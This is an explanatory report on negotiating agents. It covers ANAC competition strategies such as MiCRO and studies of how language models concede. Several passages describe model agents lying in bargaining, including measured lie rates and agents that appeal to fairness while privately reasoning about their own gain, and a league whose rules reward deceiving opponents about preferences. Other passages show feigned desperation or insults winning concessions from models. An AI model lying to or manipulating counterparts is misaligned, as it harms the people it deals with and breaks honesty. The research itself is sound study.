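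None of these curves responds to what the counterpart does. If Ben's agent works out that Ana's is following a clock, it can wait until the deadline and take $60, whatever the value of *β*. The final demand, rather than *β*, protects Ana against a patient counterpart. The choice of *β* matters more against counterparts that are in a hurry or have a clock of their own. Nguyen and colleagues note that the 1998 paper left that choice to whoever builds the system.

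### Returning the counterpart's concessions

In the second family of tactics, called behaviour-dependent, the agent responds to the counterpart's concessions with its own. Say Ana's agent is offering Ben $20, and his agent has just lowered its demand from $90 to $80. A proportional tactic multiplies Ana's offer by 90/80, raising it to $22.50. An absolute tactic raises it by the same $10, to $30. A third version averages the counterpart's recent changes, so a single odd offer has little effect.

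De Jonge (2022) points out in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* that such tit-for-tat tactics can't really exploit a counterpart that concedes too much. That is true of the pace of concessions, but the opening demands still matter. If Ana's agent opens at $80, Ben's opens at $90, and they match each other dollar for dollar, they meet at $45 for Ana and $55 for Ben. If Ben's agent opens at $100 instead, he gets $60. Ana's agent has again given him 50 cents for each extra dollar he claimed, though this time in small steps.

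Two agents that each wait for the other to concede can also get stuck. Nguyen and colleagues tested a more generous version that sometimes concedes first. When the counterpart's last concession is less than 5% of the room the agent has left to concede, the agent has a 30% chance of giving up 15% of that room. They chose these numbers themselves rather than deriving them from theory.

Faratin and colleagues also describe tactics that depend on resources, such as how many other suppliers a buyer is still talking to. An agent can combine several tactics by taking a weighted average of the offers they produce, and it can change the weights during the talks. Faratin and colleagues suggest that an agent might at first pay most attention to the other side's behaviour and then give more weight to time as the deadline approaches.

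### The competition

Researchers have compared negotiating programs every year since 2010 in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). The competition began with 7 participants and has had more than 850 in total, according to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026).

In the basic format, two agents take turns. Each can accept the other's last offer, make a counteroffer or walk away. A deal usually covers several issues, and each agent has a private utility function that scores every possible deal from 0 to 1, typically as a weighted sum over the issues. If the talks fail, each agent gets its reservation value. Every agent plays every other one over a range of scenarios, and traditionally the agent with the highest average utility wins. The organisers have sometimes used other measures. *ChargingBoul*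 (2025), a report on one of the 2022 entrants, explains that they also looked at the sum of both sides' utilities that year.

Researchers divide an agent's work into bidding, acceptance and opponent modelling. The concession formulas above are part of bidding and set how much utility the agent asks for at each point in the negotiation. When there are several issues, many offers can give the agent the same utility, so it needs a model of the opponent to guess which of them the other side would like best.

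Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents also have to decide whose name comes first on the finished work. Ben's agent has changed its demand for money several times but has never offered to give up first place, so Ana's agent can infer that first place matters to him. If he values it at $10 and Ana doesn't care about it, Ben can get $50 and first place, which together are worth the $60 he thinks he deserves, and Ana still gets her $50. Opponent modelling can therefore sometimes save a deal without either side changing its mind about what is fair.

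An agent needs a separate rule for accepting offers because it may run out of time if it waits for a better one. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real time Automated Negotiation* compares existing rules across many bidding strategies and scenarios, and proposes new rules that outperform them.

De Jonge says most of the successful ANAC agents have been adaptive. They assume that the opponent concedes on a time-based schedule, predict how far it will eventually concede, and refuse to settle for less. This works very well if the assumption is right. But if all the other agents adapt, the best response is to be stubborn, since they will concede to a firm demand. An agent can protect itself by setting a threshold below which it won't adapt, but the best threshold depends on the opponent's utility function, which the agent doesn't know.

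### The 2025 and 2026 editions

The main league in 2025 introduced a new problem in which one agent negotiates with several others in sequence and is scored on the combination of deals. In one scenario, a job hunter bargains with several employers over salary and office days, and only the best offer counts. In another, a buyer wants a total of ten units from several sellers and gains less from any other total. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially, and Aydoğan and colleagues report that the entrants' biggest difficulty was running out of memory.

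Two agents tied for first place with a score of 0.399. One, RUFL, estimated the value of future deals by searching a tree of possible outcomes to a limited depth. The other, SAC Agent, used a time-dependent concession curve, like those from 1998, but guided the concession rate with reinforcement learning. It matched RUFL even though it treated every deal as if no more would follow.

The competition also has a supply-chain league, in which agents run factories and bargain with many suppliers and customers at once. For the second year in a row, the winners relied more on simple rules suited to the market than on elaborate models of their opponents. AlmostEqualAgent, one of three agents that tied for first place in the simpler track, aims to share the surplus proportionally so that it can reach deals quickly. It scored 1.0892, against 1.0896 and 1.0895 for the other two. Sharing evidently did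 little to hurt its score in a market where it repeatedly met the same partners, but a result from one simulated market may not apply to others.

In 2026, the main league rewarded deception. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), each agent gets a score for the deal plus a share of one extra point, which depends on how accurately the two agents estimated each other's preferences. If one agent's estimate has an accuracy of 0.9 and the other's 0.6, the first gets 0.6 of the point and the second gets 0.4. An agent therefore gains by estimating its opponent's preferences accurately and by making its own hard to estimate.

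The rules also include an example of how deception can improve a deal. Two people are dividing apples, bananas and cherries. One of them likes bananas least but pretends to like them best, because she knows the other person really does. She then "gives up" the bananas in return for the apples and cherries, her two favourites, and he thinks she has made a sacrifice.

An agent that had to deal with the same people again might do worse later because of this, but the league can't measure that effect. Its agents meet the same opponents several times, but the rules forbid them to store any information between negotiations, so they can't learn that an opponent misled them last time or build a reputation for refusing inflated claims. Most of the theoretical case for deterrence depends on counterparts learning from earlier refusals, so a good result in this league gives little evidence about whether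 a policy deters anyone. Some earlier editions let agents learn from past sessions.

ANAC also has agents negotiate with people. In a 2025 pilot, conference participants negotiated 1,456 times against software, and the current Human-Agent Negotiation league held its first full edition in 2026. That edition had winners for individual advantage and for subjective evaluation, according to ANAC's *HAN* (2026). For 2027, ANAC is adding a league in which an agent and a human negotiate as a team against a third party (ANAC, 2026), which is closer to what a delegate does.

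### A strategy that counts offers

De Jonge used a very simple strategy, MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers), to test how much the sophisticated methods had contributed. Before negotiating, MiCRO lists every possible deal from best to worst for itself. On its turn, it proposes the next deal on the list unless it has already made more different offers than its opponent, in which case it repeats a random earlier offer. It accepts any offer that is at least as good for itself as the lowest one it is currently willing to make. It doesn't model the opponent or take time into account, and it has no settings to tune.

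Two MiCRO agents can divide Ana and Ben's bonus in steps of $10. If each freelancer must get at least $10, each agent's list of offers starts with $90 for its own freelancer. The agents take turns moving down their lists until they agree on $50 each.

With the client's rule that Ben must get at least $20 back in place, Ana's list starts at $80, so each of her agent's offers is $10 lower than before. Ben's list still starts at $90. If Ana's agent opens, Ana gets $40 and Ben gets $60. If Ben's agent opens, each gets $50. Ruling out a single split that would never have been the final deal therefore costs Ana $10 when her agent opens. MiCRO counts offers, so the result depends on how many deals each side has near the top of its list.

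Counting new offers does limit exploitation. To make Ana's agent concede, Ben's has to keep making new offers that Ana's will refuse, and it soon runs out of them. De Jonge proves that MiCRO never settles below a floor against any "consistent" opponent, roughly one that doesn't turn down an offer and later settle for something no better. Under the client's rule, Ana's floor is $40.

De Jonge ran MiCRO against the top agents from 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019, and it came first or tied for first in every group. He then looked for an explanation in the test scenarios, which ANAC calls domains. In 29 of the 35 domains from 2012 and 2013, both sides' floors were within 0.1 of their utilities at the Nash solution, and in 20 of them within 0.05. These domains also happen to be roughly symmetrical, in that the number of deals a side likes at least as much as the Nash solution is about the same for both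 sides. Two agents that work down their lists at the same pace therefore reach a deal near that solution.

Success in these domains is therefore weak evidence for a complicated method, because a method that ignores the opponent's preferences does just as well there. This doesn't show that opponent modelling is useless, and de Jonge says he considers it essential. He designed MiCRO as a benchmark and didn't intend it for practical use or for negotiating with people. In the largest domain, which has 390,625 possible deals, two programs could work down their lists to an agreement in 80 seconds or less, but a person would give up long before getting that far.

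### Average scores and worst cases

De Jonge's results with the 2019 agents show how an average score can mislead. Each row gives the score of the agent on the left against each opponent, where 1 is the best deal it could have got. The average includes the agent's games against a copy of itself.

| | Against MiCRO | Against AgentGG | Against KakeSoba | Against SAGA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
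| MiCRO | 0.753 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.000 | 0.75 |
| AgentGG | 0.70 | 0.747 | 0.54 | 1.000 | 0.75 |
| KakeSoba | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| SAGA | 0.427 | 0.420 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

SAGA gave every other agent its favourite deal. Agents in the 2019 competition had incomplete information about their own preferences, whereas de Jonge's experiment gave them full information, and this difference may explain SAGA's generosity. Including SAGA raises the other agents' average scores. KakeSoba, for example, averages 0.70 against the other three agents, but only 0.55 when SAGA is excluded. A tough agent can do well in a tournament by exploiting weak agents, but would do worse in a market that weak agents had left.

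MiCRO and AgentGG have the same average score, but KakeSoba gets 0.65 against AgentGG and only 0.45 against MiCRO. KakeSoba seems to be a hard bargainer, since it does badly even against itself. MiCRO's own score against KakeSoba is 0.06 lower than AgentGG's, so firmness hurts MiCRO too, but KakeSoba loses more than three times as much. If KakeSoba's designer expected to meet only MiCRO, they could raise their score from 0.45 to 0.753 by switching to MiCRO. The randomised refusals in the theory were meant to create this kind of incentive, which the average scores don't show.

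The same thing happens in three-party negotiations. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, tested a version of MiCRO against three past winners, including AgreeableAgent and a tougher agent called PonPoko. MiCRO averaged 0.814 and AgreeableAgent 0.805, a difference that may be due to chance. But a third party negotiating with two AgreeableAgents scores 0.918 if it uses PonPoko and 0.815 if it also uses AgreeableAgent. With two MiCROs, it scores 0.615 if it uses PonPoko and 0.837 if it also uses MiCRO. Being tougher therefore raises the third party's score against AgreeableAgents but lowers it against MiCROs, although the two agents' averages are less than 0.01 apart.

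MiCRO's firmness does not always get it the best result. When the other two parties are a MiCRO and a PonPoko, a second MiCRO gets 0.631, while an AgreeableAgent in its place would get 0.701. Small changes to the rule can also make MiCRO exploitable. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered a version that concedes whenever any one of the other parties has made enough new offers. Two such agents would keep conceding in response to each other while a stubborn third party waited for a deal that suited it.

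De Jonge therefore recommends looking at best responses as well as averages. He treats the table of scores as a game in which each player chooses an agent, and asks whether either player could gain by switching. MiCRO entered ANAC in 2022 and finished 9th out of 19, but a later analysis of this kind found that it formed the best equilibrium of all the agents submitted. In 2023 it came second out of 15.

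Even this analysis considers only the agents that people entered. To find an agent's worst case, a tester would have to fix the agent's policy and search for the opponent that earns the most against it. Anyone could do this after the competition, because ANAC publishes its agents' code. A company that deals with thousands of copies of one delegate could do roughly the same by trial and error. De Jonge's proof that MiCRO has a floor is stronger evidence than any ranking because it covers every consistent opponent, including ones that nobody has built.

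All these agents pursue utility without any measure of fairness. A designer could enter Ben's claim as a reservation value of $60, but that would be false, since he would rather have $50 than nothing. Without that entry, the calculation ignores the fact that he worked 60% of the hours. If his agent kept repeating its sincere demand for $60, an adaptive agent acting for Ana would predict that it won't move and give him the $60, but it would do the same for a bluffer who held out equally well. MiCRO would instead make two offers, start repeating them, and lose the bonus for both freelancers. Neither program could take Ben's reasons into account, because the basic protocol allows only offers as messages.

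## Controlled tests of how language models concede

A language model can read Ben's argument about his hours, which MiCRO and the other programmed negotiators can't do, but that doesn't mean it will concede sensibly. Researchers have had models bargain over houses, cars, factory orders and coloured chips, mostly with counterparts that want a good deal but aren't trying to manipulate anyone. Nearly all recent models reach agreement in these tests, so they differ mainly in how much they concede.

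### Opening offers and timing

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in a house sale. The seller would take $225,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Neither knew the other's limit, but both knew the $240,000 asking price and what similar houses nearby had sold for. The human results came from an earlier experiment. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides of the sale 100 times.

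Shah and colleagues measured the timing of concessions by fitting an S-shaped curve to each side's offers, which stay near one level, move, and then settle near another. Their burstiness score is high when a negotiator makes a large concession quickly. Their rigidity index is roughly the share of the talks that falls outside the period of fastest movement. A negotiator who does most of the conceding in three turns out of ten scores 0.7 on the rigidity index, and one who concedes steadily scores close to 0.

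| | Median price | Buyers' rigidity | Sellers' rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

People split the $10,000 surplus evenly, while two of the models gave all of it to the buyer. The model sellers timed their concessions much as people did, but the model buyers made small, steady concessions instead of holding firm and then conceding.

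Shah and colleagues report that buyers run by all four models opened at $225,000, the least the seller would accept, while people opened near the middle of the range. These figures are midpoints of fitted curves and can't be quite the same as opening offers, because the midpoints for people are $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers. If people had opened there, buyers would typically have been offering more than sellers were asking. In the study's follow-up scenarios, the prompts give the buyer a target price of $225,000. If the prompts in the main test did the same, the model buyers were following instructions, and we can learn little from the result about how a model chooses its own opening.

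The results of the follow-up scenarios are harder to explain away. Some buyers had other houses to choose from and were in no hurry, while others had a growing family and nowhere else to look. When given information about the house and the market, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 whichever side was stronger. When the buyer was in the stronger position, o4-mini and GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000, the most the buyer could pay and $10,000 above its target. Agents like these wouldn't adjust if Ben turned out to have another job worth $20, even though that job would change how often Ana's agent can safely accept his demand.

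Sellers run by three of the models also tended to reveal their reservation values early, against their instructions. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) found that an older model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, sometimes treated its minimum acceptable price as a target it could miss. The problem almost disappeared after they rewrote the prompt, stating repeatedly that the minimum was absolute. Average prices under the final prompt were close to the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's limits.

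The language of a negotiation can change how a model concedes. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), model buyers made nearly the same opening offers in English and Korean, but in Korean buyers then conceded less and sellers conceded much more. Prices were lower in the Korean deals, but the language also affected which negotiations ended in a deal, so the price difference can't be attributed to concessions alone.

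### Scores against a fixed counterpart

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, and their results suggest that better models negotiate better. Shah and colleagues conclude that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models, but they tested only four small models from one company, too narrow a sample to establish this, and most of the 13 are much newer. Each of the 13 negotiated prices in TERMS-Bench, where the counterpart is a simulator with fixed rules. All of them went through the same 1,800 negotiations, so differences in the results come from the models. When a model bargains with a copy of itself instead, a low price could mean a soft seller or a tough buyer.

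The simulated counterpart has a hidden reservation value, a degree of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Each new offer closes part of the gap between its last offer and its reservation value, and closes more of it when urgency is higher. A language model puts the counterpart's moves into words but can't change them.

The counterparts fall into six families. Candid and Taciturn counterparts act mainly on their hidden limits and urgency, while Expressive and Strategic ones react more to the agent's last move. Candid and Expressive counterparts also reveal their stance in their messages, which Taciturn and Strategic ones mostly don't. Stochastic counterparts make noisy offers, and Adversarial ones bargain aggressively. In a third of the negotiations, no price suits both sides, so the agent should walk away.

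For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran three simple programs that concede 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. A seller who asks $100 and would accept as little as $60 would next ask for $99.60, $96 or $88. Because the researchers knew the simulator's rules, they could also compute a near-optimal policy against it. The table gives results for some of the agents in the cases where a deal was possible.

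| Agent | Share of surplus won | Deals closed | Share won in closed deals | Percentage of computed optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 69.9% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 61.1% | 66.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 52.3% | 56.6% |
| Concede 30% | 38.7% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Concede 10% | 29.0% | 94.5% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
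| Concede 1% | 27.3% | 92.2% | 29.6% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 36.3% | 22.2% |

In tests by Shah and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 won the most surplus and GLM-5.1 came closest to the optimum, though the differences between them are within the margin of error. GLM-5.1 got better terms but lost about one deal in twenty. GPT-4o-mini did worse than all three simple programs because it missed nearly half the possible deals. Among the simple programs, the one that conceded fastest did best, even when counting only the deals it closed.

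Judging by the scores, the computed optimum takes roughly nine-tenths of the surplus. It can do so because the counterpart has no view of fairness. The counterpart is more likely to accept a better offer, but it walks away only from offers that are worse than its limit. The benchmark therefore can't penalise a model for offering $10 of the $100, which Ben's agent might well refuse. Doubao, which averaged slightly over half of the surplus, came second to last among the 13 models, and an agent that sincerely aimed for equal splits would rank about the same.

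*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) found similar agreement rates when 18 models ran a simulated business and bargained with suppliers. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, and the model refused in 72 of those. A model that accepted every opening quote would have kept half of the bargaining range. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81%, and Kimi K2.6, the lowest scorer, kept 60%. Experience didn't seem to help. When buying the same item again from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models paid more than they would have if the prices they had already won had come in random order.

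Zhang and colleagues found that each model kept the same bargaining style across all the counterpart families. Some opened with high demands and conceded little, while others compromised quickly. This consistency makes a model easier to evaluate, but also easier for counterparts to exploit.

### Knowing what the other side wants

If Ana's agent knows that Ben wants his name first on the finished work, it can offer him that in return for money. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make such trades. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, model, delivery date and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice to use it as leverage. The main experiment used Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations for each arrangement. Each side received a score,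 where 0 is as bad as no deal and 1 is its ideal contract.

| Who has the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller information about the buyer helped the buyer and hurt the seller. The models' written reasoning showed that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and usually correctly, but sellers tended to use this knowledge to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different options on the car's model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who hadn't.

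The prompts may partly explain the sellers' generosity, since they told agents that "making a deal is important" and that any deal above their limit was better than none. But the buyers had the same instructions, and in the main experiment they tended to hold back what they believed the sellers wanted. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller again helped the buyer, by almost exactly the same amount. But DeepSeek's buyers were more accommodating than Qwen's, so only the sellers' generosity appeared in both models.

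The opening price predicted the final price much better than either side's actual preferences did. An opening offer that pulls the final terms towards itself is called an anchor. The researchers didn't assign opening prices at random, so other factors could have influenced both prices, but how much the agents valued price apparently wasn't the main one. An agent that bargains this way rewards its counterpart for opening with an extreme price.

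Cosentino and colleagues then tried to teach the agents to trade. Before each offer, an agent had to write down something to give, something to ask for in return, and a package that combined the two. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to the Pareto frontier. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a new down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then planned to include accessories in return for cutting the allowance to $5,000. Each proposal made sense by itself, but together they shifted the dispute between terms without resolving it.

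More recent models can use some kinds of information better. Zhang and colleagues gave agents correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits, which closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the computed optimum. Telling Opus 4.7 the counterpart's actual limit, urgency and stance closed the whole gap. Claude Opus 4.6 still fell short with the same facts, and GPT-4o-mini barely improved. A strong model may therefore exploit known facts about the other side well but act poorly on probabilities. Ana's agent should keep her reservation value to itself, even though some of the models it meets would make little use of it.

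Messages from the counterpart, however, seemed to do more harm than good. All 13 models won less from counterparts whose words revealed their stance than from those that hid it. The loss ranged from about 1 percentage point of surplus for GPT-5.4 to 6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to models conceding too much to a friendly tone and responding badly to a threatening one. In a version with price histories from Amazon, the loss shrank for all 11 models tested, perhaps because they had an outside price to rely on. Ana's agent can't ignore Ben's messages, because they will contain his reasons, but it could at least check whether its next offer would change if the same reasons came in a colder tone.

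### Delay and the pull towards an even split

Models can be slow to reach good agreements. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer and a seller bargain over how many units to order and how much to pay. Each unit costs $30 to make and retails for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). They have up to ten rounds, and each round of delay multiplies a side's payoff by a factor between 0.4 and 0.9, which both sides know. If the factor is 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first.

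Nine models, three tiers each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, negotiated against copies of themselves. Researchers compared the results with a theoretical equilibrium in which both sides reason perfectly about their incentives and the hidden demand.

| | Rounds | Deals reached | Surplus before cost of delay | Surplus after cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier models | 3.25 | 100% | 98.9% | 65.3% |
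| Middle tier | 2.93 | 99.9% | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Lowest tier | 2.75 | 96.8% | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All models | 2.98 | 98.9% | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Theory | 1.25 | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |

The best models used their extra rounds to find better contracts, but the delay cancelled their advantage. Qwen3-Max, the slowest, captured 98.7% of the available surplus before accounting for delay and only 50.8% after. GPT-5.2 was more than a round faster and kept 76.9% after delay.

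The delay penalty is meant as a stress test, since a round between two models takes only seconds. For Ana and Ben, who lose nothing by waiting a few seconds, the 95.4% figure is more relevant than the 66.2%. Delay would matter more if a person had to approve every offer. A more serious problem was that 19.2% of the weakest models' negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side. Top-tier models never agreed to such a contract when they played against themselves.

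Telling the agents how patient each side was strongly affected how they split the surplus, though less than theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13%, but the model buyers got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, the equilibrium share was about 91%, but the model buyers got 71%. Both agents received the same patience figures as facts, whereas a real counterpart would have no particular reason to believe them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a user in a hurry would benefit from telling her agent to act patient.

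Models tend towards an even split, but some come closer to it than others. Averaged over the four patience settings, buyers got 40% of the surplus when OpenAI's models negotiated against themselves, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. In mixed pairs, a Gemini-3-Pro buyer got 79% from a Qwen3-Max seller, while a Qwen3-Max buyer got 61% from a Gemini-3-Pro seller. Ana's share could therefore depend on which company made each agent, even if neither user mentioned fairness.

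An even split can also waste value when the two sides need different things. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two agents divided resources they needed for different projects, and an unequal division could leave both better off. The agents asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and in nearly half of those the joint outcome was worse than it could have been. They seem to have chosen equal amounts to avoid finding out what the other needed. But models don't reliably split things the way people do. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one model in twelve matched the average human offer of 40% in the ultimatum game.

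### Offers that give too much

Models and people can end up with similar totals by bargaining in very different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had players trade coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had private values for the other colours. If blue chips are worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, both can gain by trading them for green ones. Each player made three proposals, which the other two could accept or refuse.

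The researchers ran the game with 216 people, then repeated the same starting positions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built Bayesian program, which kept probabilities for the other players' values and updated them after each decision. In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o captured 62%. Across all versions, the Bayesian program captured 74% to 80% and Gemini 42% to 45%.

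People mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, though these weren't necessarily equal in value. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and their proposals were more likely to leave them worse off. Other copies of the same model usually accepted their offers. The Bayesian program asked for more chips than it gave, and the other players often rejected its offers.

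GPT-4o could be generous without losing much because the other players in its games were equally generous. Qian and colleagues never mixed people, models and programs in one game, so we can't tell from the scores how much GPT-4o would have lost to the Bayesian program. Even in these games, GPT-4o often missed better trades because it accepted offers quickly. For example, a player who swaps nine red chips for nine blue ones might gain $1.80 but then have too few red chips left for an offer worth $2.00.

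These were 2024 models. Qian and colleagues also tried the later Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades. The other experiments are also dated, since Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 came out in 2025. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* included no Claude model. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) is more current and covers 39 models, including versions of Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. It rates them in a bargaining game the way chess players are rated, so the ratings show which models tend to win but not how they concede.

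Current models can still fail to reach an easy deal. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 over an item that cost the seller $35 and was worth $41.40 to the buyer. Both knew that some price would benefit them both, and they had four messages to find it. The seller asked for $70, the buyer offered $32, and the seller came down to $55, but they ended without a deal. One conversation can't establish how often this happens, but the first two offers used half the messages and revealed little about either side's limit.

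### Fairness without a disagreement about fairness

None of these experiments gives the two agents sincere but different views of what deal is fair. Most give each agent a profit to maximise and then score the profit, the agreement rate or both. Stastny and colleagues did train agents on conflicting ideas of fairness, but those agents learned simple games and didn't negotiate in language. A model can score well on profit by resisting bluffs or by taking advantage of reasonable people, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

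Some researchers measure fairness, but they choose the standard themselves. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested buyers and sellers on 160 tasks and checked whether their deals were efficient and reasonably even. Claude's deals reached the Pareto frontier 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4's 14.5%, but only about 8% of either model's deals were both efficient and fair. The fairness test multiplies the two sides' shares and requires at least 0.20. An even split scores 0.25 and a 60/40 split scores 0.24, so Ana's and Ben's proposals would both pass. The test excludes very lopsided deals, but it can't settle who should get the $10 that Ana and Ben disagree about.

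A test of honest disagreement would also have to make sure that the claims were honest, because models don't always mean what they say. *PieArena* (2026) measured lie rates of about 40% for Gemini-3-Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much lower rates for xAI's models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that agents appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning privately about their own gain. Asking a model to argue that Ben deserves $60 could therefore produce a bluff that reads like a sincere claim. The experimenter would have to give Ben's agent a principle to follow and check that the agent still accepted that principle when it favoured Ana.

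A camping exercise in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) is closer to the freelancers' problem. Two groups divide packages of food, water and firewood, and the score is the sum of both groups' points. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed a division worth 39 points. The other group's leader threatened to walk away, and Opus said it would accept the leader's version, worth 37. The leader agreed immediately, but had been set to accept the 39-point division if Opus had proposed it again.

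Opus didn't have access to that information, and saving the deal was worth far more than the two points it gave up. But it conceded before checking whether it needed to. In another case from the same exercise, the leader's reasons come from a real conversation between two people, and the leader explains them only if the model asks. Ana's agent could ask Ben's agent a similar question before moving from $50, since the answer may reveal something Ben wants more than the last $10.

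## Competitions and pressure tests: how concessions are extracted

In the camping exercise, the other group's leader threatened to walk away, so Claude Opus 5.5 gave up two points it could have kept. A determined opponent would have repeated the threat or tried something else. Several research groups have tested models against determined opponents that people wrote or instructed to win.

### A contest in writing instructions

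In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, entrants wrote only an agent's instructions. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, which the organisers told to forget its prior knowledge of negotiation. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted instructions for the sale of a used table, a scenario they hadn't seen. After getting feedback, 197 people entered the final round, which had three scenarios. Only the price was at stake in the sale of a chair, while in a tenancy contract and a job contract the sides could gain by trading one term for another. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, and the two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations.

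GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own case). One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the instructions, and the two sets of scores largely agreed. The table shows how much an agent's earnings differed on average when its instructions scored 50 points higher.

| Scenario | Deals reached | Warmer: all negotiations | Warmer: closed deals only | More dominant: closed deals only |
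|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | 75% | +$6 | −$6 | no clear change |
| Used chair | 68% | +$3 | no clear change | +$4 |
| Job contract | 69% | +112 points | −33 points | +28 points |
| Tenancy | 63% | +226 points | −90 points | no clear change |

Warm agents tended to get worse terms but earned more overall, because they reached deals more often. With warmth held constant, dominance did not reliably affect whether an agent reached a deal.

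The 157 people who entered both rounds made their instructions colder and more dominant for the second, although warmer agents had earned more in the first. They may have looked only at the deals their agents closed, where warmth was a disadvantage, and not at the ones their agents failed to close.

Agents also rated how satisfied they were with each negotiation. In the table sale, 50 extra points of warmth raised the counterpart's rating by roughly half a point overall, but by only 0.02 points among negotiations that ended in a deal, so counterparts mostly valued having a deal. We can't tell whether friendly words produced the extra deals or whether agents with warm instructions also made softer offers, though the worse terms suggest that softer offers were at least part of the reason.

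The agent that earned the most points in the two contracts had instructions to privately analyse its role, priorities, price limits and the other side's likely aims before it began negotiating. It also received the second-highest satisfaction ratings in the competition. An agent can therefore get good terms and still satisfy its counterpart when there is something to trade. This is harder when the two sides dispute a single sum, as Ana and Ben do.

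Warmth and dominance together explain 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned, so they poorly predict the result of any single negotiation. The agents also had no memory of earlier negotiations, so they could not learn which opponents conceded easily and seek further concessions from them.

### From feigned desperation to flat refusal

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) had already shown how easily one model could sway another. Its test platform, NegotiationArena, has three games. In the trading game, one player starts with 25 units of one resource and 5 of another, the second player starts with the reverse, and each tries to end up with as many units as possible. In the ultimatum game, the players negotiate how to split $100, and both can make counteroffers over several turns. In the sale game, a seller whose item cost 40 to make bargains with a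 buyer who would pay up to 60, and neither knows the other's figure.

GPT-4, the best model at the time, paid an average of about 41 as a buyer, which left the sellers almost no profit. In the trading game, however, it sometimes offered ten units of the resource it had plenty of for three units of the other, even though only the total number of units counted.

Agents that pretended to be desperate earned about 20% more against an ordinary GPT-4. Aggression could work too. In one ultimatum game, a player offered $50, and the other replied with an insult and a demand for $60. The first player called this a fair trade and accepted. A confused reply could also win a concession. When GPT-4 proposed an even split, GPT-3.5 suggested that they each give $50, though it had no money to give. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake and then offered $60.

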